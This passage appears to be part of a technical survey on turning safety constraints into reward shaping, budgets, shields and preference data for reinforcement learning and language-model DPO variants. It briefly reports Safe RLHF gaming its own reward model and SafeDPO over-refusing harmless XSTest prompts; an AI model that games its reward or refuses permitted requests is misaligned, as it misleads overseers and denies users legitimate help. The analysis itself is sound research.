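Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget to its value at the next step. The reward is unchanged while the remaining budget z is at least zero and becomes minus infinity once z falls below zero. Any policy with a finite return in the new problem therefore stays within the budget with probability 1, and the best such policy is also the best under that constraint.

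This is equivalent to a limit on each run and stricter than a limit on expected cost. In the two-route example, the remaining budget after the first step is (0.5 − 1)/0.9 ≈ −0.56 on the short route and 0.33 on the long one. Because the short route exceeds the budget, the agent must always take the long route, for a return of 7.2.

Computers can't train with infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty n. They prove that the optimal value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but warn that in some settings the policy for a large n may not approximate the infinite-penalty policy well. In tests on a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with extreme costs, while 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, probably for numerical reasons. On the same task, methods that constrain expected cost met their limit on average by favouring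 performance from some starting positions and safety from others. *Sauté RL* avoided this, though it doesn't prevent violations during training. When the researchers removed the budget from the state and kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious and left part of its budget unused. The extra state variable also lets a designer change the budget after training. An agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 handled budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

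Tracking the total exactly can take a lot of computation, because different histories lead to different totals. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard when the limit applies at every moment. Its workaround groups similar totals and rounds them so that they never overstate the true cost. The resulting policies achieve at least the optimal value but may exceed the budget by a chosen ε, so the new problem is slightly looser than the original. The method runs in polynomial time as long as single costs are not too large.

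Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, combine a larger state with a potential. Their tasks never restart, and the constraint applies to the long-run average cost. The added state z is the total overspending so far, and the reward for a step becomes

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

Over T steps these terms telescope to minus the final potential. Grześ sets the final potential to zero so that shaping doesn't change the task, whereas here the final potential is the penalty. Φ is zero while the agent is under budget. Above the budget, it grows quadratically with the overspending, then linearly. Its slope acts as a multiplier that increases with the overspending up to a fixed maximum. The reward is a fixed function of the larger state, so the agent doesn't have to keep adapting to a changing multiplier. With finitely many states and a known margin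 in the constraint, total overspending and total lost reward both grow no faster than about √T. Overspending per step therefore shrinks towards zero, though the agent can still exceed the budget at any particular time.

### Shields and local constraints

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that are too dangerous. If the shield blocks only the actions that could take the agent out of the viability kernel, the new problem is equivalent to "never fail". A shield that blocks more actions imposes a stricter constraint. In either case, the guarantee applies to the agent together with its shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

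Blocking actions is too strict when the designer allows a small probability of failure. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds the permitted probability of failure to the state. With each action, the agent assigns a permitted probability to every possible next state. The average of these must not exceed the current permitted probability, and each must be at least the smallest probability of failure achievable from its state. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and an action leads to a crowded street or an empty one with equal probability. If the agent can drive in the empty street without any risk, it may assign 0 to that street and 0.2 to the crowded one.

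They prove that every policy that uses only the current augmented state meets the limit, both during and after training, and that the best such policy's return approaches the best safe return as the estimates of the smallest failure probabilities improve. These estimates must not be too low. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true values from below, so the method uses variants that compute upper bounds. It also needs a finite problem and full knowledge of the transitions that matter for safety. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) extend the approach to nested requirements, which a budget on expected cost can't express. An example is the requirement that, with probability 0.95, a robot always remains in states from which it could avoid a collision with probability 0.99.

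*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a related method, ProSh, for handling expected costs in unknown environments. Its motivating example is much like the two-route example: the best feasible policy randomises equally between two actions, but both an ordinary shield and *Sauté RL* forbid the riskier one. ProSh gives each action its own share of the budget and requires only that the shares average no more than the total. In the two-route example, the short route needs a share of 1 and the long route 0.2. If the agent proposes to take the short route every time, the shield mixes in the long route with probability 0.625. The average is then 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the result is the best feasible policy.

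The proof that ProSh preserves the best feasible policies covers only deterministic environments. When an action has several possible outcomes, ProSh leaves the same spare budget in each, so the agent can't keep more of it for the outcome where it would add the most reward. Expected cost can also exceed its limit by up to an amount that depends on how well ProSh estimates the lowest achievable future cost.

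Chow and colleagues also replace the single limit d on a whole run's expected cost with a condition for each state. Their Lyapunov function L gives every state an allowance for future cost, with L(s₀) ≤ d. In each state, the expected immediate cost plus the expected allowance of the next state must not exceed the current allowance. If a policy meets this condition in every state, applying the condition repeatedly along a run shows that the policy's expected cost from the start is at most L(s₀), so the policy is feasible.

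The choice of L determines whether the best feasible policy meets it. If the designer of the two-route example starts from a safe baseline policy, always taking the long route, and uses its expected cost as the allowance, then L(s₀) = 0.2 and the agent can never take the short route. With L(s₀) = 0.5, the agent can reach p = 0.375. Chow and colleagues construct an allowance that is certain to admit a best feasible policy if the baseline is close enough to such a policy. If the baseline in the example falls short of p = 0.375 by δ, their condition requires 4δ ≤ 0.4δ (treating the costs as undiscounted), so it holds only when the baseline is already the best policy. The condition is only sufficient, and the allowance of 0.5 works even when it fails.

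### Limits on the probability of failure

A designer may want failures to occur in at most 5% of runs but have an algorithm that accepts only expected costs. The usual replacement charges 1 for each unsafe step and limits the expected total. A run with at least one unsafe step has a total of at least 1, so

probability of failure ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

Limiting the expected number of steps in danger to 0.05 therefore guarantees that the probability of failure is at most 0.05, but the reverse isn't true. A policy that fails in 4% of runs and spends ten steps in danger each time meets the probability limit but violates the new constraint, because its expected count is 0.4. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a constraint on a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint without being equivalent to it.

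They become equivalent if each run can count at most one unsafe step. Berducci and Grosu do this by ending the run at the first violation. However, they discount the cost and describe the result as a failure probability discounted over time. Discounting loosens the constraint. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so a policy that fails at that step in 10% of runs has an expected cost of 0.037 and passes a limit of 0.05. For runs of at most 100 steps, a budget of 0.05 × 0.37 ≈ 0.018 restores the guarantee, but it also rejects some acceptable policies whose failures come early.

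Limiting the average fraction of time in danger is looser still. An agent that is unsafe for one step in every 100-step run is in danger 1% of the time but fails in every run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts from a relaxation that satisfies the probability limit on average, then tightens it enough to keep the original level of safety up to a chosen time. For 100-step runs, limiting danger to 0.05% of steps keeps failures to at most 5% of runs.

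All these differences disappear when the limit is zero, because an expected count of zero, discounted or not, means that failure has probability zero. This is one reason absolute constraints are easier to translate than partial ones. Even absolute constraints can be formulated in different ways. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists limits on a run's total cost, on the states it may visit and on the cost of each step, and notes that researchers have not fully worked out how they relate. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects the known relations between the common formulations.

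### Choosing a reformulation

| Reformulation | Main conditions | Compared with the original constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Potential on the cost, budget lowered by its expected starting value | Zero potential where runs end | Equivalent for expected cost; changes limits on the running total |
| Fixed Lagrange multiplier | Bounded signals, a policy with room to spare, the right multiplier | Same best value; infeasible policies may tie with the best feasible ones |
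| Multiplier updated during use | The same, plus unbiased cost measurements | Holds in the long run, with nearly the best reward; may be broken for long periods |
| Penalty on the excess of expected cost | Zero duality gap, weight above the right multiplier | Same best feasible policies |
| Squared penalty on the excess | Finite weight | Usually looser |
| Remaining budget in the state, infinite penalty | Costs never negative | Equivalent to a limit on every run; stricter than one on expected cost |
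| Probabilistic shielding | Finite problem, known safety dynamics | Never looser; nearly the same best return |
| ProSh | Deterministic environment, accurate cost estimates | Same best feasible policies |
| Lyapunov constraints | A feasible baseline | Stricter; keeps a best policy if the allowances are large enough |
| Expected count in place of failure probability, same limit | No discounting | Stricter; equivalent if each run counts at most one failure |
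| Discounted cost of the first failure, same limit | Run ends at the failure | Looser |

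## Turning a safety constraint into preference data for language models

These reformulations all start from a numerical cost, but developers of language models often have comparisons instead. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt, picks the more helpful one and marks each as safe or unsafe. Several recent methods change these comparisons so that ordinary training on them is meant to enforce the safety constraint. These methods treat the prompt as the state and a complete answer as a single action, whereas the methods that divide a score among tokens treat each token as a step.

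### The regularised objective

Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which can usually follow instructions already. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which is the reverse of β's role in the earlier formula for entropy bonuses. For each prompt, define

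π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Adding a number k(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(k(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt therefore give the same policy. This is potential shaping for a one-step run. If the signal is a cost, its limit must shift too, as before.

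### From comparisons to a policy

For two answers y_w and y_l to the same prompt, the earlier model of noisy human judgement, known as the Bradley–Terry model, becomes

P(y_w over y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, combines this with the formula for π*. Solving that formula for the reward gives

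r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the difference. Write δ(π) for the log-odds log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x). Then

P(y_w over y_l) = σ(β[δ(π*) − δ(π_ref)])

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained, π, and minimises the average of −log P over the recorded comparisons. Training requires no reward model and no new answers from the language model. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is an implicit reward.

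The derivation recovers π* only under several assumptions. People must choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with finite rewards. The reference model must give some probability to every answer that matters, and the trained model must be able to represent π*. The data must be sufficient to determine how often people prefer each answer. For each prompt, the comparisons must connect all the answers, directly or through other answers. Training must also reach the minimum.

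### When the reference model favours the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for one more condition. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, here means training against a separate reward model.) They state that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data,

δ(π_ref) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

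In other words, the optimal policy must favour the preferred answer in every pair.

Suppose β is 1, the reference log-odds are −3 and the reward gap is 2, so the condition fails. The formula for π* gives optimal log-odds of −3 + 2 = −1, so a model trained on the reward is still more likely to give the rejected answer than the preferred one. When it gives one of the two, it gives the preferred one 27% of the time, up from 5% in the reference model.

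With unlimited data, DPO ends in the same place. People choose the preferred answer with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If training raises the log-odds by u, the expected loss is

−0.88 log σ(u) − 0.12 log σ(−u)

This is lowest where σ(u) = 0.88, so u = 2 and the final log-odds are −1. The two methods agree even though the condition fails, and both retain part of the reference model's bias.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues conflicts with this result because the two halves of its proof make different assumptions about the labels. The half that proves equivalence assumes they are random, as in the calculation above. The other half assumes a pair is labeled in only one direction and shows that pushing the log-odds above the optimum then lowers the DPO loss. But this also happens when the condition holds. With reference log-odds of 0, the optimum is 2, and raising the log-odds from 2 to 3 lowers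 the loss on such a pair. The argument therefore doesn't show that the reference model causes the difference.

Finite data creates a real problem. If a dataset contains one verdict per pair, the loss keeps falling as the log-odds rise, so a sufficiently flexible model has no finite optimum. Several verdicts per pair reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the example, ten independent judges would all choose the same preferred answer 28% of the time, in which case the estimated reward gap would again be infinite. A flexible reward model trained on the same verdicts has this problem too. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fisch and others in which DPO's implicit rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred answers often ended up with almost no probability.

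In practice, training stops before the log-odds become infinite, so the final policy depends on the path training takes. The size of each DPO update on a pair is proportional to σ(−β[δ(π) − δ(π_ref)]), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model improves on the reference. With β = 0.1 and reference log-odds of −47, it falls to about 0.01 by the time the two answers are equally likely. A model that has improved on the reference can therefore spend much of its training still giving the rejected answer a higher probability.

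Large negative log-odds are common. Yang and colleagues measured the log-odds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and found a standard deviation of about 47, while the average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20. The condition was violated by 45.5% of pairs. Length may explain part of this. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a long, good answer can be less likely than a short, bad one even if the model has no tendency towards bad content.

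Yang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the reference model by training it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. The resulting models won 15% to 17% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, after adjustment for answer length. CPO, their alternative, won 24% to 28%. CPO adds a term that directly rewards the model for favouring the labelled answer, so its objective differs from that of reward-based training. The results give good reason to start from a sound reference model, but they don't show that DPO and reward-based training diverge, because the experiment didn't include reward-based training from the same damaged references.

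### SafeDPO: a hard constraint as reordered pairs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to a hard safety constraint. The model must maximise the regularised objective while giving no probability to any answer with a positive cost. Earlier methods mostly limit the expected cost instead. The table compares the two constraints for one prompt, with β = 1 and a cost of 1 for the unsafe answer.

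| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum without a constraint | Optimum with no unsafe answers | Optimum with expected cost of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but unsafe | 0.5 | 3 | 0.806 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Helpful and safe | 0.3 | 2 | 0.178 | 0.917 | 0.871 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.079 |

The first of the method's four steps replaces the reward of every unsafe answer with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the formula for π* gives unsafe answers zero probability and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as in the fifth column of the table. This step requires the reference model to give safe answers at least some minimum total probability m on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this requirement mild because a refusal is always available.

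They then justify the infinite penalty as the limit of a finite one, C, assuming bounded rewards. The optimal policy's total probability of unsafe answers is at most ε if

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − m)/m) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

If rewards span a range of 5, β is 0.1 and m is 0.01, a penalty of 6.15 is enough to keep unsafe answers to one in a thousand.

The third step avoids having to know the rewards. Under the new reward, any safe answer beats any unsafe one with certainty, so the safety labels are enough to correct the comparisons:

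- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is left out.

Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss on these pairs equals the loss on comparisons generated by the new reward. Ordinary DPO on the reordered data therefore targets the constrained optimum if DPO's assumptions hold and the safety labels are correct.

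The last step subtracts a margin Δ inside σ for each pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, so the safe answer has to gain more before the loss becomes small. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged.

That proof concerns a limit that training never reaches. The safe answer is preferred in every mixed pair, so the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the safe answer's log-odds rise and the unsafe answer's probability approaches zero. A finite margin makes no difference in that limit, but it can make a large difference during training. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the settings in the main experiments, the weight of a mixed pair in the update starts near 1 instead of 0.5, and it falls to 0.5 only after the log-odds have risen by Δ/β = 100. With Δ = 50, the trained model became less helpful.

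Leaving out pairs of unsafe answers creates a similar gap between theory and practice. The optimum gives unsafe answers no probability, so their relative order doesn't matter. But if every recorded answer to a prompt is unsafe, the prompt drops out of training, even though it may be one where the reference model most needs correction.

### Safety gains and over-refusal

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training comparisons with safety labels. A separate cost model classified 97% of SafeDPO's test answers as harmless, compared with 39% for ordinary DPO trained on the helpfulness labels. GPT-4 classified all of SafeDPO's answers as harmless. When pairs with an unsafe preferred answer were removed and none were swapped, only 50.5% of answers were harmless, so most of the gain came from training the model against unsafe answers.

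Human judges rated 94% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 50% helpful. For Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains separate reward and cost models and adjusts a multiplier, the figures were 93% and 50%. The judges rated 43% of the reference model's answers safe and 87% helpful. Its helpfulness rating was high partly because the judges were told to ignore safety when rating helpfulness.

The XSTest benchmark measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF and none for ordinary DPO. All of SafeDPO's answers to the unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's.

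At the exact optimum, the hard constraint can't cause the refusals that Kim and colleagues attribute to it. In the table, the safe helpful answer is about 11 times as likely as a refusal in all three optima, because removing unsafe answers doesn't change the odds among the rest. If every helpful answer to a prompt is safe, the constraint has no effect on that prompt. Strict safety therefore doesn't require the extra refusals. They must come from training, for instance because the model learns to avoid words that often appear in dangerous requests.

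### Constrained DPO: a budget on expected cost

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the limit on expected cost. The method first trains a reward model r and a cost model c. For a given Lagrange multiplier λ, it relabels the recorded pairs by drawing preferences from the Bradley–Terry model with the combined reward r − λc. It then runs DPO on the new labels, estimates the expected cost of the resulting policy, adjusts λ and repeats.

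Like an entropy bonus, the KL term gives each multiplier a single best policy. In the table above, λ ≈ 4.37 produces exactly the last column. The proof requires the relabelled dataset to be large enough, and to fit the new preferences well enough, to recover r − λc. It also assumes the two models are correct, so any error in the cost model passes into the labels.

Comparisons alone aren't enough to train a suitable cost model, because they leave an unknown constant in the costs for each prompt. The model therefore also trains on labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe, which push the costs of safe answers below zero and those of unsafe answers above it.

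With a limit of 0, the best version had an average cost of −0.58 and a reward of 4.26, measured on five answers to each of 2,000 prompts. Ordinary DPO had a higher reward, 6.16, but a cost of 12.45. A Safe RLHF model had a cost of −11.64 and a reward of only 0.39. The best version's costs varied widely, and if they were roughly normally distributed, more than 40% of its answers would have a positive cost, which SafeDPO's constraint forbids.

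### Other losses for the same safety labels

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, describe SafeDPO's margin as a heuristic and derive it from a finite penalty C on unsafe answers. For two answers to the same prompt, the optimal log-odds are the reference log-odds plus

(reward gap − C × difference in safety labels)/β

In the table's example with C = 5, the unsafe answer's reward is 1 higher than the safe helpful answer's, but its penalty is 5, so its log-odds over the safe helpful answer fall by 4. One of the losses that Nguyen and colleagues derive has the same formula as SafeDPO's, with C as the margin.

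The formula is the same, but it is applied to different data. The derivation uses the original helpfulness labels, in which people sometimes prefer the unsafe answer, and the optimum is finite. SafeDPO uses swapped labels, in which the safe answer is always marked as preferred. The practical version of BSO also swaps labels and leaves out some pairs, because a large C makes training unstable. Its exact optimum is then the same as with an infinite penalty, whatever the value of C. C affects only how training proceeds, as Δ does in SafeDPO.

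In tests on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, BSO improved on SafeDPO in both helpfulness and harmlessness, using a loss that gives mixed pairs more weight. Nguyen and colleagues tried values of C from 5 to 50 on the smaller model. A value of 30 worked best, and harmlessness dropped at 40 and above. Giving mixed pairs too much extra weight made both helpfulness and harmlessness collapse, although every version of the loss has the same optimum in theory.

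In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) conclude from the same problem that designers should stop deriving losses from an optimum. They argue that training rarely converges, so the form of the updates matters more. Their method, also called Suan, has one term that favours the preferred answer and another that keeps each answer's probability near its reference value. They do not claim that the method is equivalent to a constrained problem.

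The second term addresses a weakness of DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it decreases even when the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2, if the rejected answer's falls by 5. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be unsafe. This can't happen at the exact optimum, because comparisons with those other answers fix their odds too, but nothing in the loss prevents it when there is only one pair per prompt. Cherednichenko and Klypa observed a marked fall in the probability of preferred answers under both DPO and SafeDPO.

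They compared the methods on eight models. The figures for harmful requests come from AdvBench, a set of 500 such requests.

| Method | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.6–37.4% | 1.8–9.6% |
| SafeDPO | 15.6–20.1% | 0.6–3.4% |
| Suan | 5.2–9.7% | 8.5–15.3% |

Suan refused fewer harmless prompts than SafeDPO but complied with more harmful ones, so the choice depends on which error is worse. SafeDPO's advantage on harmful requests is also hard to interpret, because the quality of its answers fell sharply on some models, and a model that produces useless text will rarely help an attacker. On one general benchmark, Gemma-2 scored 4.09 out of 5 before preference training and 1.71 after training with SafeDPO.

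### Implicit rewards on new prompts

All these derivations assume that training finds the right odds for every prompt, but most prompts a deployed model receives were not in its training data. According to Yang and colleagues, Lin and others found in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalises significantly worse than an explicit reward model when the data change. This finding applies directly to the trained policy, because the implicit reward is the policy's log-probabilities measured against the reference.

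An explicit reward model can also be misleading. When Kim and colleagues scored answers with models closely resembling the ones Safe RLHF had trained against, Safe RLHF got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. That lead disappeared with independent evaluators, because Safe RLHF had learned to score well on its own reward model.

Even a perfect implicit reward can't serve as a safety score across prompts, because it equals r(x, y) − β log Z(x), and Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt. In the table's example, log Z is 2.52, so the safe helpful answer, with a reward of 2, has an implicit reward of −0.52. On a prompt where every answer has a reward of 2, each answer's implicit reward is 0. A monitor that flags answers below −0.5 would flag the first answer and pass the others, although they all have the same reward.

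## What survives when values and policies are approximated

Most of these guarantees compare policies but don't cover how a program finds a good one. In a small problem, the program can store a separate value for every state and action. A neural network can express only some policies, and updating its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. A transformation may therefore preserve the correct ranking of all the available policies and still change which of them training finds.

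### Policies the network can express

Potential shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's expected return, so the best policy that a network can express remains the best. The potential may use information that the policy doesn't have, such as the position of an obstacle outside a robot's view. Exact return decomposition also preserves the best expressible policy, because it leaves every policy's return unchanged.

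A transformation that preserves only the optimal policy is less robust. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 10, 9 and 0, and transformed returns of 10, 0 and 9. A is optimal either way. But if the network can't express A, training on the transformed returns will favor C, the worst policy, over B, which is nearly as good as A. Designers rarely know whether their network can express the optimal policy, so they have good reason to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

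Some constraint reformulations also depend on which policies the agent can use. The proof that a penalty on excess cost is exact relies on zero duality gap, which assumes that the agent can use any policy. In the two-route example, a penalty weight of 3 made p = 0.375 the only optimum. If the network can express only "always short" and "always long", the short route scores 9 − 3 × 0.5 = 7.5 and the long route 7.2, so the agent always takes the short route and incurs twice the budgeted cost. A weight above 3.6 would prevent this. Adding a potential to the cost and shifting the budget to match doesn't have this problem.

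### Shaping as a choice of initial values

The equivalence that Wiewiora proved between a fixed potential and higher initial values follows from comparing single updates in a table of values. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, each update moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Take one learner that receives shaping rewards and another that doesn't, but whose initial values are higher by Φ(s). If Q is the shaped learner's table, the two learners' errors on the same step are

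with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

without shaping: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so both tables change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s). If the learners choose actions only by the differences between values, as most do, they also behave identically.

A poor potential can therefore slow learning as much as poor initial values can. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, finding the goal may take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low. In deterministic environments, the time stays polynomial if the initial values are too high.

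The equivalence requires a table of values, the same sequence of experiences for both learners, and a rule that chooses actions based on the differences between their values. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls such conditions "unrealistically strict". Neural networks don't store values in a table, and it is difficult to set a network's initial weights so that its output equals Φ. Wiewiora left restricted representations of the state to future research.

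With a restricted representation, shaping can change which action the agent prefers after training. Suppose action A ends the run with a reward of 3 and action B ends it with a reward of 2, in both of two states that the value network can't tell apart. Without shaping, the network learns values of 3 for A and 2 for B. Now give the states potentials of 4 and 0. The shaped rewards for A and B are −1 and −2 in the first state and 3 and 2 in the second. If 90% of the data on A come from the first state and 90% of the data on B come from the second, the network learns −0.6 for A and 1.6 for B. The agent then chooses B, although A still has the higher shaped return in each state.

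### Adding a constant to the potential

In an endless task, adding a constant to the potential has no effect on the ranking of policies. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what it does to learning. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those where a run ends, which raises the reward of every other step by b. On its first update, an action's value rises only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ) times the initial value. To make the sign of this update depend on the potential alone, they recommend

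b = (1 − γ) × initial value − usual reward per step

They tested a range of offsets on a grid and on two standard control tasks, Cart Pole and Mountain Car. They used a table for the grid and a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network, for the control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. They based the potentials on the distance to the goal in the grid, the pole's angle in Cart Pole and the car's speed in Mountain Car.

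| Task | Usual reward per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward at the goal | 0 | Only the recommended offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps |
| Grid, penalty per step | −1 | Only the recommended offset sped up learning, and some of its runs got stuck |
| Cart Pole | 1 | Offsets of zero or below beat training without shaping; those above zero scored near zero |
| Mountain Car | −1 | Only offsets of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 did best |

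The offset determined whether the agent solved a task or failed at it, although all these potentials are equivalent under the theorem. The agent probably fails in Cart Pole because the offset rewards ending a run. With γ = 0.99, an offset of 1 lowers the other potentials by 100 while the final potential stays at zero, so ending a run earns an extra 100. A run usually ends because the pole falls. Balancing still earns more in total, but an untrained agent has to learn this first. The control tasks are small, with ten training runs per setting, so the best offsets may not carry over to larger problems.

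Large potentials can also penalize progress. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 ≈ −0.1. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some small changes the wrong sign. This doesn't alter the final ranking of policies, but it can misdirect early exploration.

### When shaping makes learning worse

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely in proportion to the returns that follow them. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between two actions that end the run with rewards of 3 and 1. With a standard one-parameter policy, the update is half the reward for one action and minus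 half the reward for the other.

| Potential of the state | Possible updates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −3.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

A potential close to the expected return removes noise, and one far above it adds noise.

The Cart Pole experiments appear to show much worse damage, but the shaping theorem doesn't cover them, because their potentials depend on actions and the agent didn't add them back before choosing. With a bonus for following a good controller, the agent scored 499 out of 500 when the bonus was simply added to the reward and 9 when it was used as a potential. With a bonus for doing the opposite of the controller, it scored 9 when the bonus was added and 500 when it was used as a potential. The first bonus was 5 for agreeing with the controller and −1 for disagreeing. Used as a potential,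 it lowers the learned value of good actions by 5 and raises that of bad ones by 1, so it steers the agent away from the controller's advice. The opposite bonus steers the agent toward that advice for the same reason.

One of their tests used the car's speed in Mountain Car as the potential, which the theorem does cover. The agent scored 0 out of 1, against 0.63 when they added speed directly to the reward. This fits their proof that shaping adds nothing to the average update, so the agent still has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn. Müller and Kudenko's DQN solved Mountain Car with a potential also based on speed, but it used a different algorithm and received a penalty at every step. Whether a potential helps therefore also depends on the algorithm and the original reward.

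### Stored rewards and changing potentials

Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. The potential may change between storing a step and training on it, and Bahrpeyma distinguishes several options for which version to use.

| Treatment of a stored step | Does the shaping theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded reward | Yes, to each original run, but not to a mixture of steps from different runs |
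| Recompute both potentials with the current function | Yes, for the current potential; only the learning changes, because the target moves with each revision |
| Recompute only the next state's potential | No, because the terms no longer cancel |

The recorded rewards can make the agent prefer the wrong action, though Bahrpeyma treats them as a problem for optimisation only. Suppose actions A and B earn 1 and 2 and lead to the same state. Its potential is 0 early in training and 5 later, and γ is 0.9. If the buffer holds only early examples of B and late examples of A, the recorded reward is 2 for B and 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for A. Future rewards are the same after either action, so the agent prefers A. The error disappears once the potential stops changing and the old steps have left the buffer. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

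Some algorithms add the rewards from several steps before relying on an estimated value. The theorem still applies to these sums if the potentials match from one step to the next, but not if the program mixes versions of the potential within a sum.

### Critics that supply their own potential

A critic is a network or table that estimates values during training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the critic's current estimate, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential. They prove that the values converge when the critic is a table and η is positive and below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Each action's learned value is then its original value minus η/(1 + η) times the optimal value of the state, so the actions in each state keep their order.

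With γ = 0.99, the limit on η is about 0.005. On 40 Atari games, the best value overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the limit. The proof assumes that each update replaces the old value completely. Suppose a state has one action, which ends the run with a reward of 1. With η = 2, a full update replaces Q with 1 − 2Q, giving the diverging sequence 0, 1, −1, 3, −5. If each update moves Q only a tenth of the way to the new value, Q settles at 1/3. Exceeding the limit therefore doesn't always prevent convergence. If the critic converges, the potential becomes fixed and the theorem applies to the result, but the theorem can't show that a network will converge.

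Adamczyk and colleagues report faster training on Atari. However, for each game they compared the best of six shaping scales against training without shaping, which favours their method.

### Normalising the combined reward

Programs often divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Once the estimate settles, this multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, which can change how the algorithm learns but not which policies are optimal, unless the algorithm has a fixed entropy bonus. Large shaping rewards increase the spread, so the task reward is scaled down further and the entropy bonus has more influence.

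Subtracting the average reward is riskier because it changes the task when runs can end at different times. In Mountain Car without shaping, every step earns −1. Subtracting the average leaves 0 for every step, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately and, where appropriate, normalising them separately.

### Errors in estimated costs

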